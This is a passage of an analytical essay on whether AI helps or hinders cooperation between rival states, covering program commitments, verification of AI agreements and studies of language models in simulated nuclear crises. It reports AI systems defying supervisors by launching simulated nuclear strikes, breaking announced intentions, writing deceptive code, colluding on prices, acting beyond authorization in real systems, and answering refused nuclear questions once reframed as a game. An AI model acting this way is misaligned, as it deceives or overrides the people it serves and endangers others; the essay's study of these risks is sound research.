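Unfair agreements are stable too. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for games played once, but it covers only outcomes that the players can reach by choosing independently, whether or not they randomize. The lopsided arrangement in which B always restrains and A races half the time, giving A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5, therefore needs no repetition. Both can submit the same program, which follows this plan against a copy of itself and races against any other program. B accepts because it would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

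B would prefer the reverse arrangement. If the governments have not settled this disagreement, A may submit a program that requires a payoff of 4 for A, while B submits one that requires 4 for B. The programs will not match, so both will race as punishment, and each state will get 1.

Each government therefore has a reason to fix its demand before the other does. The danger is greatest in chicken, where mutual racing is worth −1. A state that visibly locks its delegate into racing gets 5, since its rival then gives way. But if each state needs time to check what the other has done, both might lock in before either finds out. A state then does better by locking in if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the states are evenly matched and each is unsure of the other, each locks in with a probability of two-thirds. Both do so 44 percent of the time, and each state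 expects a payoff of 1, compared with 3 if neither could commit and both held back.

Dafoe and colleagues recognise that their proposal has risks. An AI system that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat, and one that understands a partner's aims also understands the partner's weaknesses. Those who cooperate well can do so at the expense of outsiders, as companies do when they fix prices.

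Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate would usually do more good than harm. One reason they give is that equal gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, just as equal training leaves two chess players evenly matched. The race to commit is a counterexample, because both states have the same power to bind themselves and both are worse off for having it. They accept that their argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful with each other. Deterrence is less reassuring when a delegate can commit its government before anyone has checked what the other side is doing.

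The type of commitment may matter more than its strength. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than those one party can make alone. A program that commits a government to restraint only if the other government runs a matching program has no effect until both adopt it, so it is of little use for extortion unless its terms are unfair. A safe Pareto improvement also needs both sides' consent, but a government can lock its delegate into racing without anyone else's. AI would therefore help more if states could make joint commitments before they could make irreversible commitments alone.

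### Can a program bind a government?

All the results so far assume that the program a government shows is the program it runs. A government could show the agreed program and secretly run one that always races. Its rival's program would restrain, and the cheat would get 5. If the rival has a probability d of discovering the switch in time to race as well, cheating is worth

5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d.

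This is no better than mutual restraint when d is at least 0.5, so the rival needs to catch at least half of such switches before the programs act. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that secure hardware and tamper-proof recordings could help, and AI systems might assist with inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on a less demanding kind of commitment, which the other side can verify afterwards. Later verification can deter a government that cares about future penalties, but it comes too late if the first betrayal gives the cheater a decisive advantage.

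Governments would also be reluctant to reveal everything, because a rival that can read a delegate's code may work out the worst terms the delegate would accept. Duclaux and colleagues describe full transparency as a strong assumption and study programs that get only partial information about each other. In their experiments with simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs gradually displaced less successful ones. This suggests that a partial view of a rival's delegate could be useful, although real delegates would be far more complicated.

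A harder problem is that a government can overrule its delegate. Tennenholtz noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. Suppose both programs choose restraint, but one government orders its engineers to race anyway. That government gets 5 and its rival gets 0, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. The program has only provided a prediction of what the government would do if it obeyed the program.

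To restore the agreement, a government must lose at least 2 points, the difference between 5 and 3, when it overrules its delegate. Patell and Guest's proposed deposit of AI chips abroad could serve as this penalty. Alternatively, software could control the restricted activity directly, for example by letting large clusters of chips run only while both states' delegates approved. But a government that accepted this could not intervene if its delegate made a mistake or circumstances changed. Programs can bind governments more easily in matters that computers already carry out than in decisions that ministers and generals can make for themselves.

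### Language models that read each other's strategies

For a long time, programs were bad at analysing one another. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models may change this because they can read unfamiliar code and describe roughly what it does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them to interpret another player's strategy approximately, instead of relying on exact proofs.

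Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read strategies written as code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It was still right about 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

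Accuracy at this level could be enough for a simple agreement. Suppose two states each restrain when a model classifies the other's program as conditionally cooperative, and the models make independent errors 12 percent of the time in either direction. Each state then expects about 2.87 in the basic table. A state that always races expects 1.48, because the other state's model misclassifies it as a cooperator 12 percent of the time. But the strategies in the test came from a public library and were not written to fool a model, as a cheating government's program would be.

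In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as in the basic table. Each program could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code and wrote new programs, for a total of ten versions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

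The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not score much better than the agents they faced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The result was worse for cooperation in a second game, where agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over. In that game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

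It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents came to rely on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves and do not require access to the opponent's code. The ten rounds of play and the repeated rewriting gave the agents ordinary reasons to cooperate, so the experiment is only weak evidence that agents who can read each other's programs can cooperate without expecting to interact again.

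Glass instead tested visible strategies written in plain English. Each player submitted a short text explaining how it would divide money with others. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' texts and decided whether the first player would share the money equally or keep it all. Each strategy played every other in both roles. The winner of the nine strategies shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept the money came last.

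The payoffs made cooperation unusually attractive. Each extra dollar was worth less than the one before, so receiving a share added about five times as much value as giving one took away. In the basic table, by comparison, a restrained state gains 3 from its rival's restraint and loses 2 by restraining itself when its rival does.

Even the cooperative strategies sometimes conflicted. One refused to share with players that were generous to everyone, because they helped exploiters survive. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from a generous player. When these two met, each took the money from the other. Two governments that both favour conditional restraint could likewise come into conflict over how to treat a third state that helped a cheat.

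The language model in this tournament also applied each text as written, so players, unlike governments, could not submit one strategy and follow another, or change their minds after the model had decided.

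## The case that AI makes cooperation harder

AI systems that could help governments reach an agreement could also make that agreement harder to keep. Rivals cooperate more easily when they can judge each other's power, have time to correct mistakes, gain little by moving first, expect to deal with each other again, and know who did what. Advanced AI could weaken all of these conditions, even if no government wanted a confrontation.

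### Power that is hard to judge

Fearon's account of war helps explain why hidden strength is dangerous. In the earlier example of a disputed income stream worth 10, where war would cost each side 1, both states agreed on A's chance of winning. Now suppose A has secretly built better AI and puts its chance at 0.9, while B still thinks it is 0.6. A expects 8 from fighting and B expects 3. No division of 10 gives both sides at least that much, so they fight. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their estimates differ by no more than 0.2.

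AI could make rival states more likely to disagree widely about their relative strength. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House collection, points out that governments could count missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Revealing a capability may not help either, because if a state demonstrates a new cyber weapon to prove its strength, its rival can start building a defence against it.

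Kreps nevertheless concludes that faster development could improve stability. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast and visible progress would shorten that period. AGI could then forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and governments whose systems gave similar forecasts would misread each other less often.

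Kreps's argument depends more on visibility than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training, and she accepts that a state may lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the pace itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Even perfect visibility would not remove Powell's commitment problem, which gets worse when power shifts quickly. Kreps therefore makes a good case for openness but a much weaker one for acceleration.

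### Reasons to strike first

Suppose each of two nuclear states loses 100 if the other strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself (because some of its rival's weapons survive), and nothing if neither strikes. A state does better by striking if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do so. If AI could track submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to cut the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. Each state would also know that its rival's threshold had fallen, and so would have more reason to expect an attack.

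Mistakes become more dangerous too. Suppose a warning system signals an attack, and 30 percent of such alarms are real. A government with a 40 percent threshold for striking would wait, but one with a 10 percent threshold would strike unless it had time to check the alarm. AI may reduce that time. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the United States has used AI decision-support systems in its war against Iran to speed up targeting by getting information to commanders faster. Faster analysis could also expose a false alarm sooner, so the effect on diplomacy depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check the alarm or to strike sooner. The same study compared how West Point cadets and members of the public relied on an algorithm or a human analyst to identify a military target. The cadets' training appeared to make them more likely to use this help appropriately, although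 the experiment could not prove it.

In cyber conflict, states benefit from moving first partly because their weapons are short-lived. An attack that exploits a software flaw works only until the defender finds and repairs it. If AI helps defenders find flaws quickly, a state that knows of a useful flaw has a reason to exploit it early.

In his contribution to the Perry World House collection, Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike possible. He argues that nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its weapons in other ways. He expects the greater danger to come from individuals and small groups that use AI to make weapons of mass destruction or to undermine social cohesion. If he is right, governments would keep their nuclear deterrents and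 have a shared interest in stopping these people.

Karl Mueller replies that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming strike may attack to prevent it. Because such a strike cannot be tested in advance, an attacker cannot be sure that it would succeed, but a defender cannot be sure that it would fail. Mueller suggests that states can protect their AI facilities, threaten retaliation or offer reassurance. But these measures can conflict, because a state that hides its data centres to protect them also makes its power harder to judge.

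### When one side expects to win for good

A state that expects to dominate its rival soon has less to fear from future punishment. In the basic game, suppose that a state that races alone has a probability q of gaining lasting dominance, which would give it 5 in every later round. Otherwise both states race for ever and it gets 1 a round. Cheating is then worth

5 + δ(5q + 1 − q)/(1 − δ),

compared with 3/(1 − δ) for restraint. Cheating is better when

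q > 1 − 1/(2δ).

If δ is 0.9, the state cheats once it thinks its chance of dominance is above about 44 percent. Patience normally supports cooperation in repeated games, but here the threshold stays below 50 percent however close δ gets to 1, so a state with an even chance of permanent victory would cheat no matter how patient it was.

Drexler's hope of abundance is a partial answer. If dominance were worth only 3 a round, the same as mutual restraint, the limit at δ = 0.9 would rise from 44 to 89 percent. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence is another partial answer, because a rival that keeps its nuclear weapons is hard to dominate permanently. In the models of preemption, governments have a further reason to worry about who arrives first.

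### Agents that act without orders

States can punish cheating only if they know who cheated. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorization, including an Australian government portal. Such an intrusion may leave traces that lead to a company's servers in another country, but these do not necessarily show whether a government ordered the intrusion, the company was careless, or the agent exceeded its instructions. Friendly governments can probably resolve the question by telephone, but rivals in a crisis would have reason to suspect each other of ordering the intrusion.

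A small rate of accidents can ruin an agreement that relies on harsh punishment. Suppose two states restrain themselves because any apparent violation would start a permanent race, and each round brings a 5 percent chance of an unauthorised act that looks like cheating. The race then begins after 20 rounds on average, even if both governments keep their word. If they overlook half of these acts, the agreement lasts 40 rounds on average. But a government that cheats deliberately also escapes punishment half the time, so the minimum weight it must place on the next round for the threat to deter it rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, before allowing for accidents. A government can also blame its own deliberate attack on a runaway AI agent.

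The 2026 cases are good evidence that AI agents can act outside their authority in other people's systems, but much weaker evidence that a government would mistake such an act for an attack. Prompt notification would help, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. But a message saying that an intrusion was accidental is useful only if the other side can believe it.

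Simulations also give some reason to worry about military agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 language models in which models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands.

### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those decisions by drafting options and assessing rivals. Researchers have therefore tested the models' choices in simulated crises.

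In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model play eight invented countries over 14 one-day turns. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

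All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the whole simulation. They also tended to build up their armed forces, even though they could have disarmed. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks were rare, at about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear action about 7 percent of the time.

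The scoring can mislead because it adds up all of a country's actions. A country that makes many minor threats can look more dangerous than one that acts less often but occasionally uses nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without taking any violent or nuclear action, while Llama-2 took both kinds and averaged 4.44. These models are also several generations old, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

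*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models simulating similar teams in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon select targets.

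The models' simulated discussions had unrealistically little disagreement, and it made no significant difference whether the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict a rival could therefore fail to anticipate how much a new leader would change the rival's behavior.

### Deadlines, promises and accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested later models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

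At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models launched an all-out nuclear attack three times, but Payne reports that only Gemini did so deliberately. The other two times, a rule that simulated accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

The models never chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. Promises also became less reliable when more was at stake. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but it usually went further than announced at higher levels.

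GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost every match against the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at nuclear posturing. Two copies of GPT-5.2 in an open-ended game went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. With a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and it won 75 percent of its games. This fits the theory that cooperation is harder near a known final round, but the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

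The accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. They resembled the problem of unauthorised agents because only the side responsible knew that it had not intended the escalation. The models sometimes treated their own accident as an opportunity to appear unpredictable. In a real crisis, this would make it harder for a state to convince its rival that an escalation really was an accident.

A smaller experiment suggests that the instructions may have caused much of the violence. In a wargame described in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players representing two nuclear powers found ways out of a border crisis, even when one side had extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the organisers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The organisers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also make any move, whereas Payne's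 had to choose from a list, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

Other simulations suggest that both the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt affect whether models escalate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), communication reduced the number of wars in which both sides struck first, while a known end point and additional players made simultaneous escalation more common. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, reports that a prompt encouraging coercion raised escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 percent, although contaminated data make its comparisons between languages unreliable. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but made the decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. That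 test also ruled out retaliation, which removes the main reason real governments have for holding back.

### The same question, five times

In the largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models for about 380,000 answers. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and asked each model every version of every question five times, with the options in random order. This design separates a model's tendencies from the chance results of a single run.

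In crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Averaged across models, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate.

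All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Although the study measured recommendations rather than forecasts, this inconsistency is a problem for Kreps's idea that similar forecasts could steady a crisis. A government cannot easily predict a rival whose AI adviser may change its answer when asked again.

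The arms control questions bear most directly on the problem of restraint. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time, while ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. Models that were cautious in a crisis were not always willing to sign a treaty. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

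However, the models could only answer yes or no to cooperation. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Agreements in repeated games usually depend on conditional cooperation, so the yes-or-no format probably made the models look less cooperative than they were.

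These experiments show that AI advice can vary with the deadline, the wording, the options offered and chance, but not that AI advisers would make war more likely than human ones. Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people playing the same game, and the results were mixed. Neither the models nor the human experts faced real danger, which makes the comparison fairer, but both were in a very different position from leaders whose own cities are at risk.

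### Deals at the expense of outsiders

Successful cooperation between AI systems can also do harm. The clearest measured case comes from markets, where competing sellers all gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which simple learning programs set prices for rival firms. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate. With two firms, they typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have earned over normal competition. Their strategy was much like the ones that sustain restraint between states. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The extra profit was smaller with three or four firms but did not disappear.

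Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would be impractical for real firms. Language models appear to need far fewer. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that pricing agents based on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. Lin and colleagues' *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents selling several products could divide the market between them.

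AI delegates for two leading powers might similarly agree to terms that benefit both powers and hurt everyone else, for example by keeping advanced chips scarce. Such a deal would be positive-sum for the two powers but not for the world. The delegates might also work against the governments they represent if they learned that making concessions ended negotiations quickly. But markets are only a partial guide, because a pricing program can change a price thousands of times and observe the result, while states sign few treaties and argue about them in public.

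In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose using collusion deliberately, through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The cartel's power to exclude could make the standards effective, but it could also protect members from new competitors.

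## Whether rivals can check each other's restraint

Most of the agreements described so far fail if one state can race in secret. Programs that show restraint only if the other side does, chips held abroad as a deposit, and knowledge traded for restraint all require each state to know roughly what the other is doing. Checking doesn't have to be perfect, but how reliable it must be depends on what a state could gain and lose by cheating.

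### How likely detection has to be

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a state that had agreed to restraint. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a breakout gains the state G if its rival misses it and costs the state L if its rival catches it in time to respond. If the rival catches it with probability p, the state expects to gain

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is zero or less when

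p ≥ G/(G + L).

In the basic table, G and L are both 2, so the threshold is 50 percent, the same as for a government that secretly swaps the program it has shown its rival. If racing alone were worth 21, G would be 18 and the threshold would rise to 90 percent. With G at 2, a penalty that raised L to 6 would lower the threshold to 25 percent.

The chance of catching a violation depends on how long it takes as well as how thorough the inspections are. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding a violation in any month, they have a 46 percent chance of finding it within a year but only 26 percent within six months. Inspections that deter a slow breakout could therefore fail to deter a fast one.

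A government also has to guess how its rival values success and failure. If it guesses wrong and the rival cheats anyway, a 50 percent chance of detection leaves a 50 percent chance that the breakout succeeds. A cautious government would therefore want much more inspection than the formula requires.

### Inspectors who learn too much

States could in principle get that extra assurance by opening their territory to each other, and agreeing on limits would save both sides the resources that an arms race wastes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom do this because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side but not so much that it endangers the other.

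Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs a 50 percent chance of catching a breakout and its spies provide 30 percent. Inspections must supply the other 20 points. The state's payoff is 3 if it keeps the agreement and 2 if it breaks it and attacks. But inspections also reveal information useful in an attack, so every 10 points of detection they provide raises the payoff from attacking by 0.4. The inspected country can safely allow up to 25 points, where the two payoffs are equal, so a deal is possible. If every 10 points added 0.6 instead, it could safely allow only about 17, fewer than the 20 the other state needs, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

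Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however quickly a cheater could arm. With full access, a state would see a breakout begin and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is encouraging for AI, where many fear a very fast breakout. But the proof assumes that enough access would make detection practically certain and that inspections cost little compared with arming.

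Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that the side effect is often serious. Iraq, they write, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how he protected himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

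Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it. Only inspectors could tell whether an airliner factory was preparing to make bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

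A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in 1972, when satellites could count missiles without inspectors. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used narrower inspections instead. American officials had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

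Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the arms races were large, but not that fear of inspectors was the main reason they continued. Even the successes may have other explanations. By 1972, for instance, the Soviet Union had moved many of its missiles into underground silos that looked nothing like its space launch pads, so the missiles were easier to identify by satellite, even apart from improvements in satellite cameras.

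### Chips, data centres and model weights

Inspection is harder to arrange when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors then have to look closely. Widespread use across armies and industries adds to the difficulty, because a close look also reveals a great deal that the inspectors don't need to see.

A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check how it is being used. They learn little there about a country's tanks or its other industries. Satellites have been harder to inspect without exposing other secrets since the 1970s. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for many purposes, so a close inspection could reveal much more. The superpowers held several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons but never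 reached a ban.

AI has both problems too, but they are worse for some parts of the technology than for others.

| What an agreement limits | What a rival can learn from outside | What an inspection could give away |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Roughly how many a country makes or buys, but not what they are doing | How much computing power the country has, and where |
| Data centres | Their size, location and power use, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers | Military and commercial work on the same machines |
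| Model weights | Very little, since they are a file that anyone with access can copy | The model itself |

Governments would find it easiest to agree on counting chips and monitoring large data centres. Limits on what a model can do would be harder to agree on because someone would have to test the model, and a state that gave its rival the weights for testing would be giving up what it most wanted to protect.

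A state could keep its military computing in separate buildings and open only the civilian ones to inspectors. This would protect its secrets, but the closed buildings would be the obvious place to cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They defend the deal, arguing that Iran would probably have rejected complete access and that incomplete monitoring can still be enough. But a bomb programme needs enriched uranium, and the monitored plants were where Iran would most easily have made it. An AI agreement with closed military data centres would need a similar bottleneck outside them, and the supply of chips is the most likely candidate.

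### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how inspection might work. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare what its chips were doing. The others would then check that its models came from the declared work and passed the agreed tests, that no unexplained computing took place in its known data centres, and that it had no hidden ones.

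Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and main gap in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but inspectors also need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but nobody has shown how to prove from this data that a cluster did only the declared work |
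| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Engineers could add these too, but inspectors need tests for code and data designed to fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
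| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, with precedents, but some employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already possible without the other side's consent, but outsiders find the evidence hard to confirm |

The three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but a plausible answer is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived attempts to defeat it. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer-reviewed.

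Even weak layers might be enough together. If each of the three layers that depend on people had an independent 20 percent chance of catching a breakout, at least one would catch it 49 percent of the time, just under the 50 percent required in the basic table. Six such layers would catch it 74 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the detection methods fail independently, which is doubtful. A government that ran a secret project with a small, loyal team in an unknown building would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign intelligence at the same time. In the worst case, the three together would be hardly better than one. The technical layers would help because they fail for different reasons, but a power meter in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared one, so inspectors would also have to trace chips from the factory onwards.

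The technical layers are designed to limit what inspectors learn, which directly addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem. But a device that can read the traffic between a country's chips would be very valuable to a spy, and one that could also switch the chips off would be a weapon. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them for enforcement.

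### AI as the inspector

AI could make inspectors more capable. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines whether new technologies do more to reassure states or to endanger them. Technology that works from outside a country's borders usually makes agreements easier, because a rival would use it to spy with or without a treaty. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study. AI that searched these images quickly could help track mobile missiles and, presumably, find new data centres.

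Inspectors working inside a country may be unable to prove how little they have learned. A government can confiscate an inspector's notes but can't find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution is more reassuring because the government knows how much detail it can record. AI is less reassuring than such a camera because the inspected state can't be sure what its rival's software might infer from a seemingly harmless detail. The inspecting state may also refuse to explain how its software works, and even the owners of a neural network find it hard to explain. The article therefore predicts that AI will, on balance, make agreements less likely.

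But AI might also solve the problem that human inspectors remember the secrets they see. An AI system could examine a rival's training records inside a sealed computer, report only whether the rival had complied, and then be erased. Researchers have worked on a similar check for nuclear warheads, using a method called a zero-knowledge proof, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing what either is like. Such a check for AI could let a state prove that it had kept to a limit without showing its rival the model.

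Both governments would have to trust the sealed computer and its software, so both would want to study them first. But a state that has studied the system can practise deceiving it. In 1979, American officials similarly feared that the Soviet Union had learned secret details of US spy satellites and could use those details to hide weapons. An old and simple inspection system that both sides understood might therefore be easier to agree on than the most capable one, but also easier to fool. States would probably want to combine it with secret intelligence methods of their own.

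AI also gives states new ways to cheat. It can produce false satellite images and records, and even a forgery that analysts eventually expose may give the cheating state a few useful days. Small changes to an object's appearance have fooled image-recognition systems, although the article's examples are several years old and both attacks and defences have since changed. A state might also disguise forbidden training as ordinary commercial work or spread it over many small sites.

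The effect on whistleblowing could matter more. Large AI projects currently employ many people who might disclose what they are working on. If AI systems did more of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, and the checks most readily available today would weaken.

### Why time may run out during a pause

Inspection that is good enough when an agreement begins may later become inadequate, even if both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing.

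In a scenario where one country is six months behind another, the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the secret work and respond.

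During the pause, both countries go on installing chips for their customers and for safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with its square root, so a secret project started a year later can do its own research twice as fast. A simplified version of the model, with steady speeds, shows the effect. If learning from the leader at first contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, and closes a share r of the gap each month, the follower catches up in

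ln(1 + u)/r months.

With u at 3.9 and r at 0.133, this is 12 months. After a year of growth in computing power, u has halved and the figure falls to about 8 months. After two years it is about 5, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

Gan then calculates how likely detection must be to deter a breakout. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race, and a state that breaks out successfully gets 3.2. The gain from a successful breakout, G, is therefore 0.7, and the loss if it is caught, L, is 1.5, so inspectors need at least about a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. If they find violations at a rate of m per month and have w months, their chance of catching one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the required chance,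 m must be at least 0.383/w.

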